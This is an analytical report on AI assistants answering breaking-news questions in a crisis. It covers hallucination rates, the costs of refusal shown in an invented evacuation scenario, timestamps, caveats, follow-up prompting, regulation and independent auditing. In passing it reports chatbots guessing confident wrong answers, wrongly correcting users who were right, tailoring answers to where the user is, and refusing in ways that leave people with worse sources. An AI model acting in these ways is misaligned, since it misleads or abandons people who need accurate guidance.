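Models differ widely in how readily they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, reports a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model fails to get right, this is the share it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The test covers recall in fields such as law, health, business and software, not news, and an assistant in a crisis also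 has to judge the pages it finds.

Astra's 59% also does not mean that it got 59% of the questions wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. So it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. A very small model called LFM3-1.7B had a rate of only 8%. A model that knows little can get a low rate by declining to answer, so the rate measures restraint rather than usefulness.

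Assistants can show more restraint without becoming less accurate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the newer model was no less accurate. The firm has since changed the questions, so those figures can't be compared with the 59%.

The effect of abstention on the public depends on where people turn when an assistant declines to answer. Suppose that after the port explosion 1,000 people ask an assistant whether the evacuation order covers their street. For 700 of them, its confidence is fairly high and its answers are right 95% of the time. The other 300 live near the edge of the zone, where its answers are right only 60% of the time. If it answers everyone, 845 people get the right answer and 155 get a wrong one.

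Suppose instead that the assistant refuses to answer the 300 people. Its own errors fall from 155 to 35, which would look excellent in an audit. But say 200 of those people turn to social media, where 30% of the answers are right. Another 50 find the fire service's map, which is correct, and the other 50 give up. In a third version, the assistant refuses but links to the map. Then 200 people use the map, 70 go to social media and 30 give up.

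| What the assistant does for the 300 | Assistant's own errors | People who end up right | People who end up wrong | People with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers anyway | 155 | 845 | 155 | 0 |
| Refuses | 35 | 775 | 175 | 50 |
| Refuses and links to the map | 35 | 886 | 84 | 30 |

These numbers are all invented, and the result would change if people had better sources. But a refusal with no other guidance helps only when people's next source is more accurate than the assistant's guess, and in the first hours of a crisis that source is often a social feed. The assistant could also tell the 300 people to assume they should leave until they have checked the map. Some would make a needless trip, but that is a much smaller mistake than staying in the smoke.

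Companies have mostly moved away from refusing to answer. As refusals in NewsGuard's audits fell to zero, Axios reported that AI makers had updated their chatbots to respond to more prompts. A partial answer avoids much of the dilemma between answering and refusing. For example, an assistant can pass on an evacuation order and decline only to name a cause.

### Holding back summaries of breaking news

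Google already leaves AI Overviews off some news searches and shows a row of articles instead. It said in a May 2024 blog post that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news, where freshness and accuracy matter. Readers get dated reports from named newsrooms rather than a summary that may combine accounts written hours apart.

The best evidence for this policy is NPR's comparison, in which AI summaries did worse than ordinary links. The evidence is weaker for Google than for Bing. Chatbots did better than the links, which is a reason not to extend the policy to them.

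The rule also covers less than it seems to. Google showed an overview for 27 of NPR's 30 questions, all of them about recent claims. People can keep lying about a story long after it stops being breaking news. Someone near the port who searches "is it safe to open windows after a chemical fire" may also get a summary, because nothing in the question marks it as news.

Companies can also switch off summaries for individual questions. Bing stopped showing summaries for the questions they had answered badly after NPR passed those questions to Microsoft. That protects the next person who types the same words, but it may not protect someone who phrases the question differently.

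### Dates, doubts and disagreements

An assistant can timestamp each claim, say how firmly the evidence supports it, and name the parties who disagree. The toolkit includes several cases in which a date alone would have alerted the reader that the information was out of date. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC page from 2006. In June 2025 it said that two stranded astronauts were expected back in February, although they had already returned.

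An assistant needs to give the time of the fact itself, not just of the page, since a new page can repeat an old order. "The fire service ordered this at 13:00" is therefore safer than "updated 14:30", but the assistant can write it only if a page gives the time of the order. Hu and colleagues found that false dates can also mislead models.

Assistants help readers more when they name who disagrees, because a vague phrase such as "reports differ" gives an invented claim the same standing as a confirmed one. When a Swedish broadcaster asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity mixed claims from opposing sides of the war without saying whose they were. But listing both sides isn't enough if only one has evidence. The toolkit treats an answer as faulty if it doesn't convey the relative strength of opposing views.

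There is less evidence on how readers respond to these features. The toolkit documents faults in answers but doesn't test whether a date or a hedge changes what anyone believes. Caveats also take up space, and a frightened reader may want only one line. Careful presentation can also mislead. Forum AI studied chatbots before the American midterms and found that the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

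### Correcting the question first

If somebody asks why a drone hit the port, a good first sentence is "Nobody has confirmed that a drone hit the port." To write it, the assistant has to check whether the strike happened before it searches for the reason, because that search will mostly return pages by people who already believe it happened.

Caveats are more useful near the top of an answer because readers stop early. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but doubted its value "if you have to scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach it. In NPR's test, AI search summaries rarely included a caveat anywhere.

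Assistants risk correcting users who are right. When the Portuguese broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this "a misconception" and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. The two astronauts had spent more than nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Such mistakes would probably be more common in the first hour of a crisis, when true reports are as thinly sourced as false ones. The opening line of an answer should therefore call a claim "unconfirmed" unless there is positive evidence against it.

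Assistants may also tailor their answers to the person asking. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian broadcaster that the main target was the European Union. Neither answer is absurd, but people in each place would think their own region was the main target.

### Asking for a second look

Users can improve an answer themselves. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield adapts SIFT, his widely taught routine for checking online claims, to chatbots. The user pastes in the claim, mostly ignores the first reply, and then asks for "the evidence for and against" it. Pasting in the claim first gives the assistant context. When Caulfield skipped that step and asked for evidence that a bowling company was bad for league play, the reply read like advice on whether to go bowling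 that night.

Caulfield ran more than a thousand tests while working with Google on a course about its AI Mode. He found that almost any neutral follow-up, even "What should a person know about this issue?", improved the answers on average. He graded the tests with an automatic rater he built himself and gives no figures, so this experienced teacher's finding is not yet a measured effect.

The wording of a follow-up question seems to matter. TELUS Digital, a technology services company, tested four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions and found that asking "Are you sure?" rarely improved the answers, according to eCommerceNews, though the result may not apply to news. "Are you sure?" gives the assistant no new information, whereas a request for evidence can prompt it to search again.

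Checking a second time can't find evidence that doesn't exist yet, so it should help more a few hours into a crisis than at the start.

Few people will learn this routine, so Caulfield wants companies to build evidence-based follow-up questions into their products. The companies could go further and have the assistant run the second pass before it shows anything, though readers would wait longer and computing costs would rise. The extra pass might also backfire with some models, as Hu and colleagues' page-by-page check did with GLM-4.7-Flash.

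### Searching in the language of the place

Most wrong answers in the BBC-based test began with a failed search, so better retrieval may help more than a more capable model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* supports this. Models that relied on what they had learned in training had F1 scores of about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Letting them reason at length added only 0.06, and web search was not enough either. Giving them a curated set of good evidence helped most.

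An assistant could search in the language of the place where the event happened as well as the user's, and keep a vetted list of local newsrooms and emergency services. Caulfield told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him in English. Few English speakers would have found it with an ordinary search.

Somebody has to maintain such a list, and a crisis may break out somewhere that doesn't have one. Local outlets also aren't always independent. Forum AI found that chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of answers about foreign policy. Readers may also be unable to check a source in a foreign language. Copilot, for example, supported an English answer about Viktor Orbán with a five-year-old documentary in German. Showing a translated line from the source next to the link would be a simple remedy.

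### What companies promise and what the law requires

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The latest version includes an instruction to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources", NPR reports. The 2025 editions also ranked a confident right answer highest, no answer above any wrong one, and a confident wrong answer lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra's readiness to guess fits poorly with that ranking. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed, and Microsoft said it encourages users to review sources. None of these statements includes an error rate, a time limit for correcting a wrong answer or a plan for emergencies, so it would be hard to show that a company had broken one.

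The law mostly regulates things other than these design choices. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies, from August 2026, to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A chatbot can comply with both rules and still give wrong information about an evacuation zone.

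The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public debate, elections and public security. They must pay for a yearly independent audit, and in a crisis the European Commission can order them to take extra measures. The law covers Google's search engine, including its AI summaries. It is less clear whether it covers stand-alone chatbots, because it was written with search engines and social platforms in mind.

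Britain's Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal content and material harmful to children, so it doesn't cover most wrong answers about the news. The order that lets publishers withhold their work from Google's AI features protects publishers but sets no standard for the answers those features give.

Full Fact's annual report *A system under strain* (2026) recommends that Britain adopt duties on systemic risk like the EU's. It also recommends requiring AI systems to state their sources, uncertainty and limits, especially on health, politics and finance, and requiring their makers to keep crisis plans that outsiders can audit and test. British law doesn't yet require these measures.

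### Who could check

Full Fact is also developing a benchmark, a standard test for comparing assistants. It argues that no independent body systematically evaluates whether assistants are accurate, transparent, timely, consistent and responsible. Its account of the February trial does not give the benchmark's questions or scoring, though the trial's before-and-after design is a natural model. Full Fact would also need to report how many questions were used.

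*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) has 22,066 questions about British government services. A news benchmark needs new questions all the time, because a death toll can change within hours, while the answer to a question about a passport fee may hold for a year.

The models change quickly too. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026), so the restraint measured in Argon is weak evidence of how the app behaves now. If Google kept up that pace, a yearly audit would cover about one model in thirty.

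Access is a harder problem than speed. The developer channel that Full Fact used allows regular automated testing, but, as OpenAI and Google objected, most people use a different product. Full Fact says it can't tell which version people get in apps. NewsGuard avoided this objection by typing its questions into the chatbots by hand, but that limited it to 30 questions, which a company can dismiss as too few.

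Companies can check their own products at scale, but they have a stake in the results, as Google's late retest of Full Fact's claims shows. Broadcasters and fact-checkers know the subject but compete with assistants for readers. Regulators can demand access, but they don't score individual answers under any of the rules above.

The most workable arrangement would probably be for an independent body to write the questions and grade the answers. The law would require companies to give that body automated access to the same product the public uses, with a record of which model and search settings produced each answer. As a cross-check, volunteers could install a browser extension like the one in Agarwal and Sen's experiment to collect the answers they see.

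The body should also keep some questions secret, because companies fix the wrong answers they hear about. Google told NPR that it had already updated some of the answers in that test. Secret questions would show whether the fixes reach beyond the published ones. Artificial Analysis keeps some of the questions in its recall test private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is no sign that companies had trained for the public ones. News questions would be easier to keep secret, since nobody can write them until the news has happened.
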